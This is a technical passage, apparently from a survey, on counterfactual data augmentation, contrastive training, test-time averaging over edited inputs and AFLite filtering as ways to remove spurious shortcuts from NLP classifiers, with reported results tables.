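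(1 − a)/(2(1 + a))

and lowers the threshold to 1/2. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the same effect myopia and analyse it with a different measure, the angle between the trained classifier and the ideal one. With the same variances and lengths, their formulas also give 1/2.

The threshold also depends on how misleading the spurious feature is. If x_s predicted the wrong label at test time as strongly as it predicted the right one in training, the error from training on originals would rise to 7/18. Edits would then need to cover only an eighth of the robust signal to be worthwhile. Incomplete pairs are therefore most likely to help on challenge sets that reverse the feature's correlation with the label, and most likely to hurt on ordinary text where the feature is uninformative.

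### Testing one type of edit against another

Joshi and He tested the idea on real text by using linguistic rules to sort Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits into six types. The last column shows the number of training examples of each type, including the originals.

| Type | Example | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Resemantic (replace a short phrase) | "saw" → "had just met" | 2,760 |
| Lexical (replace words with others of the same part of speech) | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 |
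| Insertion | "the man" → "the tall man" | 1,462 |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" → "the person" | 562 |
| Quantifier | "many children" → "three children" | 344 |
| Negation | "is fetching" → "is not fetching" | 200 |

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on each of the three largest types of edit. Each training set contained 700 originals and 700 edits, and a comparison set contained 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy in percent on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

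| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered it by seven on lexical edits and by 14 on negation. This training also helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on resemantic edits carried over much better than training on the other two types. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase can include replacing a word.

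The size of the losses is less certain than it looks in the table. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the 14-point drop amounts to about 11 of them. The results also depend on which training examples are sampled. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five random samples, training on lexical edits gave higher average accuracy than training on ordinary data for all six types. Training on insertions still did worse than ordinary data on four types, including negation (57.8% compared with 66.8%). The evidence that training on pairs can be worse than training on ordinary data therefore comes mainly from insertions.

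Accuracy also fell much less when most of the training data was ordinary. Models trained on 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits of a single type, were never more than 1.5 points less accurate than models trained on ordinary data. On BoolQ, where 683 of 9,427 training examples were edits, lexical edits raised accuracy on quantifier edits from 61.0% to 70.8%, while negation edits lowered accuracy on lexical and resemantic edits by two or three points. Mixing pairs into a larger ordinary dataset is thus an easy way to protect against incomplete edits, because the ordinary examples still expose the model to the features that editors left unchanged.

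### More types or more pairs

If missing edit types are the problem, a more varied set of the same size should work better. Joshi and He started with 1,400 examples containing only insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total fixed. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew. But insertions were the worst type to start from, so part of the rise could come from replacing them with more useful edits rather than from variety.

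Collecting more pairs of the usual kind helped less. Pairs gave higher accuracy on MNLI than ordinary SNLI data up to about 2,000 examples, but beyond that ordinary data gave higher accuracy. Adding more BoolQ pairs lowered the score on questions from another dataset. Additional edits tend to repeat the same few kinds of change, while new ordinary examples keep adding new features.

A better pre-trained model also gains less from counterfactual pairs. Pairs raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Results with a much larger model are also mixed. *Macro* (2026) reports fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on two classification datasets with counterfactuals from different generators. One generator's texts lowered accuracy on both datasets, and only the paper's own method improved it on both. These tests used the original distribution, however, where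 pairs seldom help much.

### Cues that the edits create

Editors who keep making the same change can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Huang and colleagues suspected that this had happened with negation in the SNLI pairs, and Joshi and He confirmed it by counting labels. In the original examples, contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", and its share grew when the edits were included.

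Models trained on counterfactual pairs did worse where this cue misleads. On the negation stress test, RoBERTa scored 57.5% after training on ordinary examples and 49.6% after training on the same number of paired ones. On MNLI examples that have a negated hypothesis but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Word overlap showed the same pattern in the data. Among pairs where the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, a larger share were entailments with the edits than without them. The effect on the model is harder to see because accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs was below 10% with either kind of training.

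In their work on competency problems, Gardner and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this. They define edit sensitivity as the probability that an edit changed the label, given that the edited text contains a particular word. If editors changed words independently of one another, a sensitivity of one half would remove the link between that word and the label in the edited texts. If every edit changes the label, the link reverses, as it does for "horror" in the revised film reviews.

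The BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets fit this analysis. In BoolQ, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer more strongly than chance could explain. Every IMDb edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many links between words and labels as the originals.

Combining edits with originals cancels the reversed link only when there are equal numbers of each. With four revisions per SNLI original, a word that editors leave in all five versions appears with its original label only one time in five, so a model trained on them could overcorrect.

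Editors can reduce both problems by also making edits that leave the label unchanged. To weaken the negation cue, for example, they could take the premise "The dog is asleep" and change the hypothesis from "The dog is resting" to "The dog is not running". Both hypotheses are entailed, so "not" no longer appears only in edits that change the label to contradiction. Gardner and colleagues warn that real edits never meet the independence assumption, so developers still need to check the word counts afterwards.

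An edit to a relevant word can create a bias as well. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested sexism-detection models on posts that contain gender words. Adding counterfactuals to the training data raised BERT's macro F1 from 0.57 to 0.65, but it also raised the share of harmless posts the model flagged from 16% to 37%. The share of sexist posts it missed fell from 64% to 33%, so the model was flagging more posts of both kinds.

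All the edits for this task turned sexist posts into harmless ones. When such an edit replaces a gender word, the word remains only in the sexist version, and the model can learn to treat it as evidence of sexism. The model is then more likely to label a harmless post about women, or a report of sexist abuse, as sexist.

Training on the hate speech edits reduced BERT's rate of false alarms on HateCheck, a set of short test cases, from 24% to 8%. Most of these edits changed emotional words rather than the names of groups, and the false alarms they corrected included statements of affection for a minority. Sen and colleagues also found that mixing edits to identity words with more general edits reduced false alarms on HateCheck without lowering F1.

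### Contrastive training on pairs

If editors cannot cover every feature, a different training loss might keep the model from ignoring the ones they miss. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first explains why cross-entropy favours the edited features. Raising the weight on an edited feature moves a pair's two predictions apart, as their different labels require, but raising the weight on an unedited feature moves both predictions the same way, which improves one and worsens the other.

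PairCFR makes two changes to training. It places each original in the same batch as its edits, and it adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. For a text i and another text p with the same label, the loss is

−log[exp(s_ip/τ) / (exp(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n exp(s_in/τ))],

averaged over the choices of p. Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, n runs over the texts in the batch with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. The total loss is a weighted average of this and cross-entropy. Most of the texts with a different label are not edits of text i, so they differ from it in many features, and the model can use all of those differences to tell them apart.

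Qiu and colleagues trained on the human-edited SNLI and IMDb pairs. The table shows NLI accuracy for three of their four models, averaged over five tests (two MNLI sets and the stress tests for negation, spelling and word overlap) and then on negation alone. All training sets were the same size.

| Model | Ordinary data | Pairs, cross-entropy only | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.4 / 41.0 | 52.7 / 35.4 | 55.6 / 39.2 |
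| RoBERTa | 64.7 / 52.5 | 63.8 / 45.8 | 66.8 / 55.2 |
| SBERT (trained to compare sentences) | 50.9 / 45.2 | 51.6 / 35.1 | 53.3 / 37.3 |

PairCFR had the highest average for each model, but RoBERTa was the only model for which it made up for the harm the pairs did on negation. Part of the gain comes from contrastive learning rather than from the counterfactuals, since RoBERTa reached 65.9% when trained with a contrastive loss on ordinary examples and automatic paraphrases of them. Another part comes from keeping each pair in one batch. Without the new loss, this raised RoBERTa's average from 63.8% to 66.0%, though it did not help T5, the fourth model.

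T5 still did better with more edits per original, averaging 58.6% on the same tests with one edit each and 64.5% with four. Training on 20,000 ordinary examples gave 61.2%. Most of the four-edit set's advantage over ordinary data came from the word-overlap stress test, which does not test the heuristics in HANS. The sets with more edits per original were also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

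Qiu and colleagues did not test each type of edit separately, so their results do not show directly that the model learned the features editors had left alone. The contrastive loss also does not distinguish unedited robust features from spurious ones. Two reviews with different labels may differ in genre as well as opinion, and the loss rewards using either difference. To separate the two kinds of feature, Fan and colleagues propose extra constraints that favour features with the same relation to the label in the original and paired data. They report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on data from other sources. When Qiu and colleagues tested this method, it raised BERT's average to 54.8% but lowered SBERT's to 47.6%, below ordinary training on pairs.

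### Looser edits

Another response is to change more of the text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues generate a new sentence about the same things with the opposite sentiment:

1. Extract the main concepts from the original, mostly nouns such as "movie" or "plot devices".
2. Take a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment.
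3. Have it write a sentence under a decoding method that strongly favours including those concepts. The prompt is either the first word of the original or its longest neutral opening.

In one example, a reviewer who had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game can't wait to buy the game for another console. An earlier automatic method changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review positive. In Howard and colleagues' version, the reviewer ends by saying they can't recommend the game.

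They trained RoBERTa on sets of 8,173 review sentences, of which 2,203 were counterfactuals. The table shows accuracy averaged over 30 runs.

| Counterfactuals | IMDb contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic, words replaced by antonyms | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Automatic, looser (neutral opening kept) | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
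| Written by people | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser edits did better than the antonym edits on all four tests, but outside film reviews they improved on training without counterfactuals by at most 1.5 points. Generating more of these edits kept raising accuracy on the contrast sets, while accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. Looser edits were not always better, since versions closer to the original gave higher accuracy on the contrast sets, Twitter and Amazon than more distant ones. Dropping the required concepts also lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb sentences.

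The labels are a larger concern. When Howard and colleagues checked a sample of 50, only about half of the sentences generated from a neutral opening had changed sentiment. The method also needs separate text for each label to fine-tune GPT-2. Positive and negative reviews provide this, but an NLI label applies to a pair of sentences, so single sentences can't be sorted by label.

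## Generating counterfactual edits with a language model

A language model can make two kinds of edits to weaken a shortcut in training data. A label edit changes the label and keeps the cue, while a cue edit does the reverse. Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers made label edits when they rewrote negative reviews of horror films as positive ones.

For example, Bias in Bios is a dataset of professional biographies. In its training data, 85% of the paralegals but 38% of the attorneys are women, so a model could use gender as a shortcut to tell the two jobs apart. Both kinds of edit weaken the link between gender and job.

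| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "She prepares documents for the firm's partners" | Paralegal |
| Label edit | "She argues the firm's cases in court" | Attorney |
| Cue edit | "He prepares documents for the firm's partners" | Paralegal |

Label edits weaken every feature that the editor leaves unchanged. These include cues nobody has identified, but also robust features, which is the problem Joshi and He found. Cue edits weaken only the feature that the editor changes, so robust features keep their full predictive value, but so do all other shortcuts. The developer also has to know the cue in advance.

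Some cues don't allow a clean cue edit. Removing "not" from a hypothesis usually changes what it means, so a developer who wants to weaken the negation cue in NLI will mostly need label edits.

### From the prompt to the training set

| Step | Label edit | Cue edit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to change | The words that determine the label | Every sign of the cue |
| Prompt the editor | State the new label and ask for a small change | State the new cue value and ask for no other change |
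| Check the result | New label correct, cue still there, text fluent | Label unchanged, no trace of the old cue, text fluent |
| Remove near duplicates | Drop edits that repeat a common substitution | Keep one version per cue value |
| Mix with the originals | Edit about equally many examples of each label | Give every label the same mix of cue values |

Worked examples in the prompt should be short. *Large Language Models as Counterfactual Generator* (2023) found that a model can follow an example's steps too closely and write unnatural text. Even examples with unreasonable content led to reasonable edits, so the examples seem to affect mainly the format of the output.

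In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus to make gender edits by changing pronouns, titles, first names and names inside email addresses. Opus could refuse an edit as infeasible. Claude Sonnet then judged the rewrite, seeing only the input, the output and the intended gender. If the rewrite failed, Opus corrected it once and Sonnet judged it again. A program also checked that the text had changed, that its gender words matched the intended gender, that it contained no profession word or substitute job title, and that it was 75% to 130% as long as the original.

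A person should still read a sample of the rewrites. In the *UNMASK* audit, six of 100 accepted rewrites had the wrong label, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 2% to 13%. A sample of 100 is large enough to detect an editor that fails half the time, but too small to show that the error rate is below 5%.

### Label edits and text from other sources

Without further guidance, a language model tends to make the obvious edit. In an MNLI example from *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022), the premise puts someone's taxes at "a hundred and thirty five" and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". Asked for a contradiction, GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are not $135". Edits like this strengthen the link between negation and contradiction that had already made RoBERTa less robust.

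CORE gives the editor words from real text to work with:

1. Train a search model on human-written counterfactual pairs, so that it finds sentences that resemble the original but have a different label. Paraphrases of the original serve as examples of what not to find.
2. Search a large collection of related text. For film reviews, this was about 8 million sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb.
3. Give GPT-3 the original, the main words of the retrieved sentences, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues wrote for crowdworkers, and four worked examples.

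For the taxes example, the search found a sentence about a sister who spent over $2,000 on a computer. GPT-3 then wrote "My taxes are probably over $135", which contradicts the premise without using a negation word.

Dixit and colleagues edited the same 1,700 IMDb reviews that crowdworkers had revised, about 7% of the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Human-revised IMDb |
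|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb only | 91.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| With human edits | 91.3 | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| With GPT-3 edits, no search | 91.1 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| With retrieved text, no editing | 91.5 | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 80.9 |
| With CORE edits | 91.2 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

Human edits gave better results than CORE edits only on reviews that people had revised in the same way, while CORE edits did better on all three other sources. The search step added about two points on Twitter and SST-2 but nothing on Yelp, so GPT-3 could achieve much of the improvement without it.

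A small set of pairs can also make fallacy detectors less likely to flag valid arguments because of their wording, which is a common error. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) trained DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, with 703 additional machine-written pairs, each containing a valid and a fallacious version of an argument. On 300 samples from Reddit, the share of valid arguments that the model flagged fell from 64% to 26.7%. F1 on the original source rose by only 0.4%, so testing on that source alone would have shown almost none of the benefit.

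A model can also lower its false alarms by flagging fewer arguments of every kind. Singh reports an F1 of 85.9% for the fine-tuned model on the Reddit samples. If that is the F1 for fallacies, the model must have caught at least 75% of them. Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters scored higher, at 90% to 94%, when Singh optimised their prompts. With simple prompts they scored 63% to 72% and flagged more than half of the valid arguments. The fine-tuned model's advantage is therefore that it does not depend on a good prompt.

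### Simulating another caregiver

Cue edits are a natural choice when the shortcut is a writer's style. In a hospital, patients with certain conditions often see certain caregivers, so a model can learn to predict the condition from the way a caregiver writes. That shortcut stops working at another hospital. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) therefore try to estimate the note a different caregiver would have written about the same patient.

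A language model imitating a caregiver's writing style can easily confuse that style with the conditions of the caregiver's patients. If a doctor mostly treats people with high blood pressure, her notes will contain many blood pressure readings, and the model might invent readings for a patient who has none. Feder and colleagues reduce this risk by taking examples of a caregiver's style from notes on patients whose medications and laboratory results are similar to those of the patient in question.

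A simpler remedy is to reweight the existing notes. Each note with condition y and caregiver c gets the weight

w = P(y)P(c) / P(y, c),

which makes the condition and the caregiver independent in the weighted data. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, half of them about patients with the condition. One caregiver wrote 475 of the notes about patients with the condition and 25 of the others, and a second caregiver wrote the rest. The 50 notes that break the pattern get a weight of 10 each, and the other 950 get about 0.53. Half of the total weight now rests on 50 notes. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted data are worth only about 190 unbiased notes.

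If an editor instead rewrites every note in the other caregiver's style, the training set contains both styles for every patient and no longer depends on those 50 notes. Feder and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the difference between the generated notes and the ones the caregivers would really have written. Unlike the bound for reweighting, it does not grow with the correlation between caregiver and condition.

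A simulation in which the cue had eight possible values tested how good the edits have to be. When the correlation was strong, training with the edits beat the alternatives even if a typical edit made only about a fifth of the intended change. Reweighting did better only when the edits were very poor.

In the main clinical experiments, the researchers altered numerical representations of the notes instead of rewriting the text. For patient i, they estimated the discharge summary that caregiver c would have written as

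x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ − xⱼ,earlier),

where j is a similar patient whose summary c did write, and the "earlier" notes date from before the discharge. They trained on MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital records, and tested on records from elsewhere. For finding medical conditions in the text, precision rose by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 compared with ordinary training, a larger gain than from reweighting. Prompting a language model for extra notes without matching the patients helped less than any other remedy they tried.

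In an experiment on restaurant reviews, the task was to predict the diner's rating, and the cue was whether a review mentions the food. The researchers selected reviews so that this cue had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. A language model rewrote reviews to add or remove mentions of the food, guided by reviews with similar ratings.

| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary dataset | Accuracy, dataset with the cue |
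|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighted reviews | 84% | 68% |
| Extra generated reviews, no matching | 80% | 62% |
| Rewrites guided by matched reviews | 84% | 75% |

Diners' ratings partly reflect the food, so removing it from a review could remove real evidence as well as the cue. The removal seems to have done little harm here, since accuracy on the ordinary dataset fell by only one point.

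### Letting classifiers choose the words

For a label edit, someone has to decide which words determine the label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, leave this choice to RoBERTa, the NLI classifier they want to improve:

1. Select the three phrases in the premise that receive the most attention from RoBERTa.
2. Mask one phrase at a time and have Qwen 2.5, a language model, write several replacements that should produce a chosen new label.
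3. Score each edit by how much it raises RoBERTa's probability for that label.
4. Pair the best edit for each phrase with one that scored below 0.7, and train Qwen to prefer the better one.
5. Generate new edits, keep those that score above 0.7, and retrain RoBERTa on the originals and edits together. The edits get a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 in the loss so that they do not dominate.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, F1 rose from 58.3% to 64.9% on a set of ambiguous SNLI examples and from 87.3% to 89.4% on MNLI. Adding the human-written pairs gave 61.3% on the SNLI set and 86.9% on MNLI.

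However, these are ordinary test sets, and the scoring step may hinder the removal of shortcuts. For example, the premise "Because the banker ran, the doctors left" entails the hypothesis "The banker ran". Changing "because" to "unless" is a correct edit that removes the entailment, since the banker may no longer have run. A classifier that relies on word overlap will still predict "entailment", so the edit scores near zero and the filter discards it. Step 4 could even train Qwen to avoid such edits. A developer removing a known shortcut should check the labels with a model that does not rely on it.

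Another difficulty is that classifiers rely on different words. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the five most important words for each of four classifiers. Depending on the measure of importance, all four had 14% to 27% of these words in common on short film reviews from SST-2 and 7% to 9% on the longer IMDb reviews. Edits that target one model's words may therefore be less effective for another.

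CoBA first uses a language model to split a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger", "feels" and "incredibly fresh". Several classifiers then vote on which words are important. CoBA treats a word as relevant to the label if it gets a majority of the votes, and as a possible shortcut if it gets only a minority. The language model changes the triples with relevant words to fit a new label, keeps those with suspected shortcuts, and writes a new text from the result. CoBA also reorders some of the other triples and deletes a few, so the new text can differ from the original much more than a hand-written edit does.

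The vote can find shortcuts that only a few models use, but it will probably miss those that most models share. In SNLI, "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions, so most models trained on it may rely on the word, and CoBA would then treat it as relevant to the label. Developers can add known cue words to the list of shortcuts by hand, which is safer than relying on the vote to find them.

CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2% on human-revised IMDb reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% on revised SNLI examples. The IMDb starting score is surprisingly low, given that Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 88.3% on revised reviews after training on 19,000 originals and no pairs.

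Jin and colleagues also trained on IMDb and tested on two other sources. They report AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Added training data | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 61.2% |
| AutoCAD (counterfactuals guided by one classifier) | 80.1% | 73.6% |
| AugGPT (generated text, shortcuts ignored) | 83.0% | 71.6% |
| CoBA | 83.2% | 74.0% |

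AugGPT generates new texts without targeting shortcuts, but its results were almost the same as CoBA's on SST-2 and within 2.4 points on Yelp. Most of the improvement could therefore come from more varied training text.

### Wrong labels and traces of the editor

A failed label edit is worse than a wasted example. If a review is still negative after the edit but is now labeled "positive", training on it teaches the model that negative words do not matter. A failed cue edit usually does less damage. If a biography now says "he" but keeps a woman's first name, the job label is still right, but part of the shortcut remains.

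Repeating the procedure can reduce such errors. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, started with unreliable edits and repeated the process over several rounds. The spurious features in the data became less informative about the label, while the intended feature stayed informative. Models trained on the resulting data also based their answers on passages that more closely matched those people had marked as relevant.

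The editor's style can become a new shortcut if edited texts are more common under one label. The Bias in Bios training data has 173 biographies of male paralegals and 13,064 of male attorneys. If a developer fills the gap by rewriting female paralegals' biographies to be about men, many of the male paralegal biographies will be machine-edited, while all the male attorney biographies will be original. The model could then learn to identify male paralegals by traces of editing, and it would fail on real biographies of male paralegals.

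Matton and colleagues guard against this by using the same number of edited biographies for each job. Matching the numbers within each combination of job and gender is safer still, because the totals for each job can be equal even when nearly all the edited men are paralegals. If there are too few texts to edit, the developer can have the same editor change an irrelevant detail in some of the originals, so that the editor's style appears under both labels.

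CoBA carries a similar risk, because splitting a text into triples and rebuilding it loses some detail. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification could create new spurious patterns, and did not extensively check the accuracy of the edits. A simple test is to train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals, which BERT could often do with the human-edited reviews. A high score is not a problem in itself, but it means the mix of labels among the edits needs close attention.

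### Averaging predictions over edited versions

Edits can also help when a developer cannot retrain the model. Matton and colleagues make a version of each new text for every value of the cue, such as one with a man and one with a woman, and average the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(xₛ),

where xₛ is the text with cue value s, M(xₛ) is the model's probability for class 1, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. If the edits are perfect and the weights do not depend on the original cue, the result cannot depend on it either.

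Choosing the weights requires knowing how the cue distorts each prediction. Let p be the probability of class 1 given only the relevant content of the text. If the cue and the content are independent once the label is known, and the model has learned the training probabilities correctly, Bayes' rule gives

logit M(xₛ) = logit p + log[P(s | class 1) / P(s | class 0)],

where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)], also called the log-odds. The cue adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text, whatever its content.

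Suppose p is 0.70 and the cue occurs in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0. The odds without the cue's influence are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The model multiplies these odds by four when the cue is present, predicting 0.90, and divides them by four when it is absent, predicting 0.37.

Equal weights give an average of 0.64, which is a little too low. The correct weight for each version is the probability of its cue value given the content. For the version with the cue, this is

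0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62,

which leaves 0.38 for the version without it. The weighted average is then 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37, or 0.70.

Calculating these weights requires the training distribution, which users of the model rarely know. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. If most paralegals in the training data are women, the model should assign a higher probability to the female version of a paralegal's biography. This works only if the model has learned the distribution of the training texts and the versions are equally natural apart from the cue.

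Equal weights need neither condition. In theory they also rank texts correctly, because raising p raises the prediction for every version. But the probabilities can be wrong, so a 50% cut-off may no longer separate the classes well.

Matton and colleagues' automatic method, Select-CTTA, chooses between the two sets of weights with three tests on unlabeled data. It uses the estimated weights if all of the following hold, and equal weights otherwise:

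- Changing the cue shifts the average log-odds by at least 0.5.
- No cue value typically receives more than 80% of the weight.
- The weights rise with the predictions in the way the theory expects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

### Results on six models

The experiments used six Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to tell attorneys from paralegals in one task and judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct in the other. Each maths example ended with a sentence in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect or was unsure. In the training data, 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women, and the user's opinion was a similarly strong cue to whether the maths solution was correct. The test data reversed these patterns.

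Some models learned to predict only the label during fine-tuning, while others learned to predict the whole text. The table shows average accuracy in percent, followed by AUROC.

| Method | Maths, whole text | Maths, label only | Jobs, whole text | Jobs, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 5.9 / 6.2 | 6.4 / 7.7 | 29.2 / 27.1 | 38.6 / 37.8 |
| Equal weights | 51.9 / 70.0 | 52.1 / 67.6 | 78.3 / 91.3 | 86.8 / 94.5 |
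| Estimated weights | 61.9 / 74.5 | 52.2 / 65.4 | 84.8 / 93.0 | 68.0 / 81.4 |
| Automatic choice | 59.7 / 72.5 | 52.1 / 67.6 | 84.8 / 93.0 | 86.8 / 94.5 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 57.1 / 68.8 | 71.5 / 79.1 | 85.5 / 93.8 | 86.3 / 94.5 |

For jobs, averaging over edits was about as accurate as fine-tuning on balanced data. As expected, the estimated weights did poorly after label-only training, because that training does not teach the model how probable each text is. The automatic method avoided this failure by choosing equal weights.

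For maths with label-only training, averaging left accuracy near chance, at 52.1% compared with 71.5% for balanced training. This is partly due to the 50% cut-off. Two of the three possible opinions push the prediction towards "correct", so by the formula above, equal weights give a prediction above 50% for any solution whose true probability of being correct is above about 13%.

The cut-off cannot explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. More likely, the model had learned less maths because the opinion revealed most of the answers in training. With a weaker cue (75% instead of 95%), equal weights reached an AUROC of 79.6%, about the same as balanced training. Even when editing the input removes a cue's influence, it cannot supply knowledge the model never acquired.

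The job results may also be somewhat optimistic, because many of the test biographies were edits written by the same editor that produced the versions for averaging. The maths task does not test editing by a language model, because a program can replace the sentence that states the user's opinion.

The same six models also relied on the user's opinion before any fine-tuning. Averaging with equal weights raised their accuracy on the reversed test from 27.8% to 56.5% for maths, but only from 66.9% to 69.2% for jobs.

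Averaging lowers performance where the cue still holds. On test data with the same pattern as the training data, the automatic method reduced AUROC on maths from 96.1% to 72.5% for models trained on the whole text. Each prediction also requires the edits and a separate model call for every cue value. A developer who can retrain needs to generate the edits only once, and for maths with a strong cue, label-only training on balanced data also gave much better results.

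## Removing the examples that reward the shortcut

Instead of writing new examples, a developer can delete those in which the cue gives the right answer. For example, deleting about 2,030 of the 2,158 entailed MNLI pairs with full word overlap would make entailments a third of the remaining pairs with full overlap, the same share as in MNLI as a whole. This would remove only 0.5% of the training data. But fewer than 400 pairs with full overlap would be left, and a model could still use nearly complete overlap as a cue.

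Deleting examples by a fixed rule also leaves cues that nobody has identified in the data. Adversarial filtering instead removes examples that simple classifiers predict too easily, whatever the reason.

### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model such as RoBERTa on a small random sample of the data, then set that sample aside for good.
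2. Use the model to turn every other example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the embeddings of a random subset, and test it on the rest. Do this many times, usually 64, with a new subset each time.
4. Score each example by how often the classifiers that did not train on it predicted its label correctly.
5. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
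6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than k examples reach 0.75 or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Earlier adversarial filtering methods retrained a full model in every round. AFLite computes the embeddings once and retrains only the linear classifiers, which takes much less compute.

The table shows one round with k = 2. The pairs come from SNLI (one is reworded), but the numbers are invented.

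| Premise / hypothesis | Label | Times tested | Times correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog is catching a treat" / "The cat is not catching a treat" | Contradiction | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" / "A man smiles" | Entailment | 18 | 16 | 0.89 |
| "A woman prepares to exercise on a treadmill" / "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill" | Contradiction | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
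| "People are throwing tomatoes at each other" / "The people are having a food fight" | Entailment | 21 | 9 | 0.43 |
| "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" / "A man giving a speech" | Neutral | 19 | 5 | 0.26 |

Three pairs reach 0.75, but AFLite removes only the top two and then trains new classifiers. If the treadmill pair still scores 0.80, AFLite removes it in the second round. If the first classifiers had relied on patterns it shared with the removed pairs, its score may fall below 0.75, in which case AFLite keeps it.

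AFLite keeps the podium pair because the classifiers usually get it wrong. But the pair's label is doubtful, since a man speaking at a podium is probably giving a speech. AFLite cannot distinguish a hard example from a mislabeled one, so filtering can raise the share of wrong labels in the remaining data.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes AFLite as an approximation of an ideal filter. A dataset's average score estimates how accurately a linear classifier can predict labels it has not seen, and the ideal filter would find the subset, of at least a given size, with the lowest average. Checking every subset is impossible, so AFLite removes the highest-scoring items a few at a time. In the example, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.50 before any retraining.

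In one test on artificial data, AFLite also removed most of a planted shortcut and left the task learnable. The points lay in two concentric regions, which a linear classifier cannot separate, but extra numbers revealed the class of 75% of them. Filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 74.3% to 52.4%, close to guessing, and a nonlinear classifier's from 89.9% to 82.5%.

### First use in WinoGrande

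*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite to build a test of common sense. The task in each problem is to identify what a pronoun refers to, and changing one word reverses the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

Crowdworkers wrote the problems in such pairs, and about 53,000 problems passed a check by other workers. The pairing did not remove every cue. In one pair, a monkey enjoys playing with balls but ignores blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can solve both by matching the positive word to the toy the monkey likes and the negative word to the toy he ignores.

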